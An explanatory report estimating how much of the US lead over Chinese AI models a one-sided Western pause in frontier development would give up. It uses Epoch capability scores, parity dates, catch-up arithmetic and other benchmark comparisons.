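# How long a lead over China a Western pause in frontier AI would give up

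## What a pause would give up, and how it is counted

A pause in frontier AI stops all development of models more capable than the best existing ones for a stated time. Its advocates want safety research to catch up with the models' capabilities. The usual objection in the United States is that Chinese companies would continue, so a country that paused alone would lose part or all of its lead. How much it would lose depends on the present gap between American and Chinese models, the supply of AI chips, and how fast a follower progresses while the leader is paused.

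In September 2026 Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), urged AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He also set a limit on how far democracies could go by themselves. They can slow down only by as much as US companies lead authoritarian states, chiefly China. Beyond that amount, in a line from the essay that Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.)

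When an open letter in 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Newsweek that China would not slow its commercial or military AI work. Wendell Wallach of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, replied that American restraint could strengthen the position of people in China who had the same worries, and that China might then pause too.

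Amodei's limit rests on subtracting the length of a slowdown from the US lead. Suppose US companies would reach some level of capability seven months before Chinese companies. A five-month US slowdown would leave them two months ahead, and a nine-month slowdown would leave them two months behind. This calculation works only if the US slowdown doesn't change the Chinese date, which is disputed. ChinaTalk's December 2026 newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats the fixed Chinese date as a common intuition and argues against it, on the ground that Chinese companies gain months by following American ones and would have less to follow.

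Amodei hopes for more time than his own limit seems to allow. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Yet in his follow-up essay of November he reportedly put US companies at rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a partisan site's account of the essay, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If it is right, and if Chinese companies keep their pace, the democracies cannot gain a year or two alone. They would first have to lengthen the lead or get China to join, and Amodei proposes both.

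### Frontier, pause and pacing

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date, released or not. The public frontier includes only released models. The two can differ by months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while before release, as ChinaTalk points out.

Pacing means continuing to develop frontier models, but more slowly than possible. Compute caps and compulsory waiting periods are forms of pacing. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

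Some proposals resemble a pause but would have different effects. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, whereas work would resume after a pause, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A company that holds back a finished model for extra months of testing delays only its release. Its engineers can build the next model in the meantime, so the frontier keeps moving even though the public frontier does not.

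A pause that included China would leave the gap roughly where it was, so the case at issue here is a one-sided pause, in which American companies stop and Chinese ones do not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei's rejection of a pause as aimed at that case. Beijing's first reaction to Amodei gives little reason to expect China to join a pause. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to his first essay by complaining of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Chinese leaders have also voiced alarm about AI, and nobody knows what they would do if US companies stopped.

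### Who would stop and who would not

Five Western companies build models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Western frontier would stop advancing only if all five stopped. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, but Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If one stopped alone, a rival would soon take its place.

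Something like this happened on a small scale in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training, on a very large body of text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay set Anthropic back by some time but did not stop progress at the American frontier.

The Chinese companies that would keep developing AI during a Western pause include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance. Alibaba is an e-commerce group and ByteDance created TikTok; the other three are younger firms that build AI models. Several publish open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These models would stay available during a pause, and American companies could keep using them too.

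The Western lead is the gap between the best US model and the best Chinese one, even though the debate is about "the West" or "democracies". All five Western companies have American owners, including Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, and Amodei's limit refers to the lead of US companies. He describes China as the autocratic country "with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". American allies matter more in the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, where Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan all play a large part.

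### Why months and not points

The US lead, or Chinese lag, is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US models in capability. To measure it, an analyst picks a test, notes the best Chinese score, and looks up when a US model first reached that score. If the best Chinese model scores 60 in December and a US model first scored 60 in May, the lag on that test is seven months.

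The lead is better measured in months than in test points. Ten points on one test have no fixed relation to ten points on another. Even on a single test, going from 40 to 50 may take a month and going from 85 to 95 a year, and near the top all the good models score about the same, which hides real differences between them. Months allow comparison across tests, and because a pause is also measured in months, an analyst can compare it directly with the lead.

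Months are an imperfect measure of the lead because the amount of progress US companies make in a month changes. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, a seven-month lead at the end of 2026 represents more progress than a seven-month lead did a year earlier.

The answer also varies with the test. A Chinese company could match a US model at programming months before it matched the same model at mathematics. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long. One way round the problem is to combine many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that draws on many benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The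 other way is to name both the US model and the test when giving a parity date, the date on which a Chinese model first matches that model on that test. A parity date means little without both.

The lag is usually measured in calendar time, which during a pause would not show how much China had caught up. Suppose the lead is seven months, the pause begins on 1 January 2027, and Chinese companies keep advancing at the speed US companies had before. On 1 April the best Chinese model matches the US frontier of 1 September 2026, so the lag is still seven calendar months. But only four months of American progress, from September to the end of December, now separate the Chinese model from the frozen frontier. For a pause, the lead therefore has to be measured in months of frontier progress at the US pace before the pause, rather than calendar months.

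### Three quantities that people confuse

Three quantities matter here: the lead on the day the pause begins (L), the part of it lost during the pause, and the date China catches up. The loss is r × T, where T is the length of the pause in months and r is the catch-up rate, the months of frontier progress, at the US pace before the pause, that China makes per calendar month. The lead remaining when work resumes is L − r × T. If the pause lasts long enough, China draws level with the frozen frontier L ÷ r months after the start and can then begin to pass it.

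The table shows this calculation for a pause that begins on 1 January 2027 with a seven-month lead, about the average lag that Epoch finds. The catch-up rates are illustrations, not estimates.

| Catch-up rate | Lead lost in a six-month pause | Lead left after six months | China draws level if the pause continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | all 7 months | none | May 2027 |
| 1 | 6 months | 1 month | August 2027 |
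| 0.5 | 3 months | 4 months | March 2028 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 months | 5.5 months | May 2029 |

A short pause would give up only part of the lead, so counting the whole lead as lost overstates the loss. At a catch-up rate of 1, a three-month pause would use up three months of the lead. At the same rate, a six-month pause would leave the US companies only one month ahead, so it would give up most of the lead even though China would still be behind.

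Amodei's limit corresponds to the row with a rate of 1, where each month of pause gives up a month of lead. ChinaTalk in effect argues that the rate would fall below 1. This arithmetic can't establish which rate is right, but the difference is large, because halving the rate doubles the time to parity.

Catching up with US companies would not by itself give Chinese companies a lasting lead. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". To inherit it, Chinese companies would have to advance beyond the last American model, with nobody ahead of them to learn from, before US companies resumed. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when it comes to whether China would push the frontier very far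 by itself.

### Compute and export controls

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which companies use to train models, run experiments and serve users. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic, which favours tight limits on chip sales to China, called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and claimed that democracies have a substantial lead in it. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, according to a White House figure reported in *Fortune* and cited by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. A national share is a rough guide to what companies can use, since Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries. Better algorithms make the same chips more productive, so analysts also refer to effective compute, which is compute multiplied by these efficiency gains.

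Export controls are the US and allied limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In September 2026 the Trump administration still restricted the most advanced chips and the equipment but was open to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Beijing has avoided in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Smuggling through Southeast Asia and the remote rental of American chips in data centres there weaken the controls. Qian still regards the volume of advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint, despite its advantage in electricity. Kumari reports that Amodei believes stricter controls and better protection against theft could widen the US lead over the next three to five years. A one-year pause starting in early 2027 would end before most of that effect arrived.

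### What an answer needs

An estimate of the loss needs four inputs. The first is the lag, which is the size of the lead on the day the pause begins. The second is the compute ratio, or how many times more compute the leading US companies have than the leading Chinese ones. It suggests how long the lead should be if Chinese companies had to do everything themselves. In practice they also benefit from what ChinaTalk calls drafting, which is making progress by following a leader, whether by training on its outputs, copying its methods, or buying data it has already paid to develop. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is the form of drafting that US officials complain about most. The third input is chip supply, which determines whether the compute ratio would hold during a pause or shrink as China made, bought or rented more chips. The fourth is the catch-up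 rate, which depends on all of these. It is the hardest to estimate because the American frontier has never stopped advancing for long enough for anyone to observe it.

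## The lag measured by release dates and capability scores

Measuring the lead in months requires a score that covers both US and Chinese models and a rule for converting score gaps into time. Epoch's index, the ECI, provides the score. The choice of conversion rule can change the estimated lag by two or three months.

### How Epoch builds the index

Epoch AI's page *Kimi K2*, about a Moonshot model, describes the ECI as a composite of more than 45 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so a plain average would overrate a model tested only on the easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

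The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, explains how this works for AI. Each model has one unknown, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty d, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of the method, the predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

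The fitting procedure finds the values of C, a and d that best match all the known results together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent and one at 160, 88 per cent. The first ten extra points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score, and the next ten add only 15. This is how the index allows for good models' scores bunching together on an easy test.

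Anthropic has adopted the same method for its own index, which scaling01 uses as a check. On Anthropic's scale, a model needs a capability of slightly under 130 to answer half the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The fit predicts a score of a little under 50 per cent for Claude 3 Opus, which scored 50.4 per cent.

Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and it scores every other model relative to those two. New benchmark results change the fit, so the scores of older models change too. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 in the data Epoch used in October 2025 and 146.8 in the data it used two months later. That difference equals about two months of frontier progress, though o3 had not changed. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same edition of the index.

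### Three ways to turn points into months

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, shows how the methods differ. It scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March).

The usual method is to look back to when the US frontier reached the Chinese score. No US model scored exactly 157.3 points, so the analyst has to choose one with a nearby score. Counting from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model to outscore Kimi K3, gives a lag of 4.4 months. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last one that Kimi K3 outscored, gives 5.3 months. scaling01 reports both figures as a range.

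*Looking forward* starts from a US model and measures how long China took to match it. This is the way to find a parity date. GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February and Kimi K3 passed it on 16 July, a lag of 5.3 months. GPT-5.4 Pro had no Chinese match by 1 September, when it was 5.9 months old, so its lag is at least that long. An average that leaves out unmatched models would be too low, because the models that take China longest to match are the most likely to be missing.

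*Dividing by the yearly gain* converts the gap in points between the best US and best Chinese models into time, using the rate at which the US frontier improves. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. An earlier fit gave about 15. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year. A seven-point gap is therefore six months of progress at 14 points a year, but 14 months at 6.

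The best released US model may already be some weeks old, and US companies have presumably kept working since it came out. The usual correction is to add the time since its release to the result of the division. Without this correction, the method gives the distance to the public frontier in months of progress at the US pace, which is the unit needed to calculate how much lead a pause would give up.

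### Epoch's average of seven months

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best US model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of the index over that period came from the United States.

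The longest lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model matched until May 2024. The lag was long more because Chinese companies started late than because the American frontier moved fast. The frontier gained less than 1.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, while the best Chinese model at the end of 2023, 01.AI's Yi-34B, was about nine points behind GPT-4. An average that includes those months is a poor guide to the Chinese companies of late 2026.

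Epoch's data for the seven-month figure end in December 2025. No Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released that April, so the lag behind o3 was at least eight months. A Chinese model surpassed it in January 2026.

### Parity dates for leading US models

The table gives parity dates calculated from Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. A Chinese model counts as matching a US model when its score is at least as high. In the last column, a score up to one point lower also counts, which is the margin Epoch allows in its seven-month average.

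| US model | Release date | ECI | First Chinese model at or above that score | Parity date | Lag in months | Lag with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 18.2 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
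| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
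| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | none by 1 September 2026 | none | at least 5.9 | at least 5.9 |

Without GPT-4, the average lag for the matched models is 6.7 months, or 5.7 with the one-point margin. The table includes four Chinese companies, so the lag does not depend on one of them doing well.

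The date when a Chinese model matched GPT-4 can shift with small changes in the scores. Epoch AI put it in May 2024, when DeepSeek released V2. In an Epoch table with data to December 2025, V2 was 0.3 points behind GPT-4, which counts as a tie. In the September 2026 scores, V2 is 1.6 points behind, too far for a tie, although neither model had changed. If near-ties count as parity, the new scores move the date to June 2024, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. If they don't, the date moves to September 2024.

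The newer scores also changed the comparison with o3, in China's favour. They put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, within a point of o3. By that measure, China had already drawn level when Epoch wrote that no Chinese model had surpassed o3.

### The open-weight lag is a different figure

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose trained parameters stay with the company. People often quote this figure as if it were China's lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap in capability scores at seven points. For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the averages were four months and eight points.

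Chinese models and open-weight models overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But some open-weight models are American. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and for a time the open-weight lag was zero while China still lagged. And some strong Chinese models are closed. Alibaba let customers use Qwen3-Max over the internet but not download it, so it counts towards China's lag but not the open-weight lag.

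The rule for a match is also looser. Epoch AI accounts for uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting its index to many random samples of the benchmark results, drawn with repeats allowed. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so a model that is probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag rose from four months to six.

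Six months is close to the Chinese lag over the same period. So the estimates of "four months behind" and "seven months behind" differ mostly because they define catching up differently. Epoch says its open-weight figure may understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the index leaves out unreleased US models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, worked through

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, too late for the September scores. Its reported score of 162 is thinly sourced. StanislavKrym, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave the number and linked to Epoch's index in a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. The September scores do include the American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April and which scored 161.7 points.

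StanislavKrym reads the index as showing that GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed 162. That gives a backward-looking lag of exactly six months, from 23 April to 23 October.

Dividing the score gap by the yearly rate of progress gives nearly the same answer. GPT-6 Astra had the best US score in September, 167. OpenAI began to release it on 3 September, according to Epoch's page on the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored five points lower, which is 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year or 4.0 months at 15. Astra had been out for 50 days when the Kimi model appeared, which adds 1.6 months and brings the total to between 5.6 and 5.9 months.

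The agreement is partly luck. GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra were each more than 1.5 points above the straight line that Epoch AI fits to the frontier, so both make the United States look slightly further ahead than its trend does. The line reached 162 on about 11 June, 4.4 months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. If the Kimi model had scored a fraction of a point higher, the first US model to exceed it would have been Claude Fable 5, which had 162.5 points in September, instead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the lag would have been 4.5 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably between four and a half and six months behind on the day it came out.

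The lag was also smallest on that day. The calendar lag grows by a month every month between strong Chinese releases and drops when the next one arrives, so a lag quoted on the day of a big Chinese launch will be much lower than one quoted the day before. If no Chinese model passed 162 before 1 January 2027, the lag measured from GPT-5.5 Pro would be 8.3 months on that date.

For a pause, the gap in capability scores is a better measure of the starting lead. Five points behind the best released US model is about four months of progress at the US pace. The remaining month and a half or so from the division represents progress that US companies had presumably made since Astra's release but had not yet put on sale. Whether to count it in the lead depends on what they have in-house.

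### How much the scores can bear

The index is an estimate, and Epoch publishes a 90 per cent confidence interval with nearly every score. For recent leading models the intervals are mostly between three and seven points wide. Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, an interval seven points wide equals half a year of frontier progress, which is as long as the lag.

Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on where its true capability falls within its interval in the September scores, which runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom, the first US model to exceed it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag on the day of Kimi K3's release would be 7.1 months. At the top, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag would be 2.8 months. The central estimate is 4.4 months.

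This range leaves out the error in the US scores. It also ignores that errors in two models' scores tend to move together. An odd benchmark that raises one strong model's score probably raises others too, so the difference between them changes less than either score. Epoch's bootstrap accounts for this by comparing the two models within each random sample. Epoch has done this for open-weight models, but its US–China average has only the one-point margin.

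Scores are least reliable for new models. Soon after Kimi K3's launch, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 158.3 from its result on another index, then at 155.5 from the first benchmark results. By September, Epoch put it at 157.3. The difference between the first two estimates amounts to more than two months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 162 was only a few weeks old when StanislavKrym quoted it.

A lag averaged over many models and days is more reliable than the lag of any one model, because the errors partly cancel out. That is a reason to trust the average of "six or seven months" more than the six months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the two agree. Averaging does not remove errors that all Chinese models share, such as those caused by training aimed at public benchmarks.

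### Has the lag changed?

Chinese companies closed most of the early gap in 2024. Since then the lag has risen and fallen with no clear trend. In the parity table it falls to 4.3 months for o1-mini, rises to 9.4 for o3 and falls back to between five and seven for the models that Kimi K3 overtook.

Running the look-back for each day with the September 2026 scores gives similar results. Counting from the first US model to exceed the best Chinese score, the lag averaged 4.9 months in 2025 and 6.3 months from January to August 2026. Counting from the last US frontier model that China had matched, the averages are 6.9 and 7.5 months. Both averages are slightly higher for 2026, but the difference is too small to call growth, given the width of the intervals. The lag also shrank during 2026. By the first count, it fell from 9.4 months in late January, just before Kimi K2.5, to 4.4 months on the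 day Kimi K3 came out.

The case for a steady lag also rests on how fast each side is improving. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to individual companies and found Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, against 14.3 for OpenAI. Anthropic was faster, at 18.1 points a year even without its strongest model. The national trend lines showed a lag of 6.1 months and no date at which China would catch up. thezvi likewise noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line.

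Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute now puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro also arrived earlier than the July trend lines implied. scaling01 had projected that Chinese models would reach a score of 161 in March 2027, with a 90 per cent range that began in late December 2026. Moonshot's own, steeper trend gave 23 December, with a range that began on 7 November. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported score of 162 is right, Moonshot passed 161 on 23 October.

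Part of that surprise may come from the index itself. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose 2.4 points between the May and September editions although the model had not changed, and a rise of that size would bring any projected date forward by about two months. Chinese companies may also have sped up since July. One model is not enough to tell which it was. If later Chinese releases also beat their trend lines, six or seven months would be too long an estimate of the lag for a pause that began in 2027.

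## Why other tests and unreleased models change the figure

Epoch puts the average lag at seven months. Other published estimates run from a couple of weeks to nine months, mostly because the tests measure different abilities and some are easier to train for than others. Nearly all the estimates date a US model from its public release, although US companies often have the model months earlier.

### Near-parity on Arena

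Arena is a website where users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a rating for each model, similar to a chess rating. In March 2026 the best US model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, which Stanford University expressed as a gap of 2.7 per cent.

The percentage means very little, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena gave every model an extra 1,000 points, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent. The 39-point difference is the figure that matters, and by the chess formula it means voters should prefer the US model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons.

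That is close to a coin toss, partly because both models can handle most everyday requests, so the stronger one has few chances to do better. A voter also may not know which of two long proofs is correct. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, describes them as a record of users' subjective preferences, not a test of absolute ability.

The scores were close together in the ratings for 9 to 15 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,487. The gap was again 39 points, after eight months of new releases on both sides. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had 1,503 points, one more than September's Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485, two fewer than the older Kimi K3, although its reported ECI is almost five points higher.

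The same list could support an estimate of a long lag, because by mid-November no Chinese model had reached the 1,503 points of Opus 4.6, which was about nine months old. But 16 points separate Opus 4.6 from Kimi K3, and the margin of error on a new model's rating can be ten points. A few points can change the estimated lag from almost none to most of a year, so the ranking is a poor way to measure it.

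Arena also ranks models on building web pages. When Kimi K3 was released in July, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that ranking, a result Axios covered in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By mid-November Kimi K3 had fallen to 19th. The best Chinese model was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place with 1,687 points against 1,838 for Claude Fable 5.2. That gap implies that voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 70% of the time.

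Percentage gaps on ordinary tests are misleading too, because they aren't lengths of time. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on the benchmark LiveBench (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In November the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE gave an October update of the same DeepSeek model 58.95 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73.62, a gap of 20 per cent, as HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reported. Since a Chinese organisation produced the SuperCLUE scores, bias towards American models is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

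### The Artificial Analysis index before and after its rebuild

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines about ten evaluations into an index scored out of 100. Many press reports that the lead over China was vanishing relied on this index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cited the index, on which only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Kimi K3.

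Even on this index the lag was longer than that. scaling01 applied the look-back method to it and found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Based on fitted trend lines, the lag was 2.9 months and Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.

scaling01 traces the difference to how Artificial Analysis built the index. Agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and short programming tasks made up 58 per cent of the weight. The company chose those weights by hand, and a point on an easy test counted as much as a point on a hard one, whereas the ECI allows for difficulty. In scaling01's view the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 was strong at exactly that, while in Epoch's first results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2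 Pro, a model seven months older.

Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to confirm the catch-up in October. It scored 55, the fourth-highest result, on Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, was then about a month old. It scored 58, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026), a post on a German smart-home site that relays another outlet's report.

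In November Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that companies could not train on most of it, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 47, though the model had not changed, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap grew from three points to 18.

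That jump combines the effects of a stronger Anthropic model, released since Kimi's launch, and a different test. Tom's Hardware lists Omniscience, which tracks how often a model makes things up, as one of the added tests, but the October edition already included a test of that name. Separating the two effects would require Opus 5.5's score on the new edition, and converting 18 points into months would also require the scores of older US models.

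The size of the new gap is uncertain. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap with the top closed models at 11 to 12 points. The article may have compared other models or used a later update of the index. It also reported that, on another measure called the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary US model within 93 days.

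### Training for the test

A company can raise a model's benchmark score without making it much better at anything else. In the crudest case, the test questions and answers end up in the training data. More often, the company trains the model on thousands of tasks in the style of a well-known benchmark, which teaches it the format and the usual tricks along with some real skill. The company can also choose which results to publish. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 covered vision or agent tasks. None covered cybersecurity, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests among them.

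thezvi thinks Kimi K3 probably looks better on benchmarks than in practical use. He noted that its published results came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) than Fable or Sol do in similar tests. He guessed that its overall lag was at least four months, with a median of six.

The estimated lag of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated a lag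 of about eight months.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It fixed the list before seeing the results. Like Epoch, it used a form of item response theory, and it weighted each field equally. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best US model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The US model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, then eight months old.

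Two of the nine benchmarks were held out, meaning that companies could not have trained on the questions. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The other was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. On PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but lost by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

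CAISI found much the same with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 two months later. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
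|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | no | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

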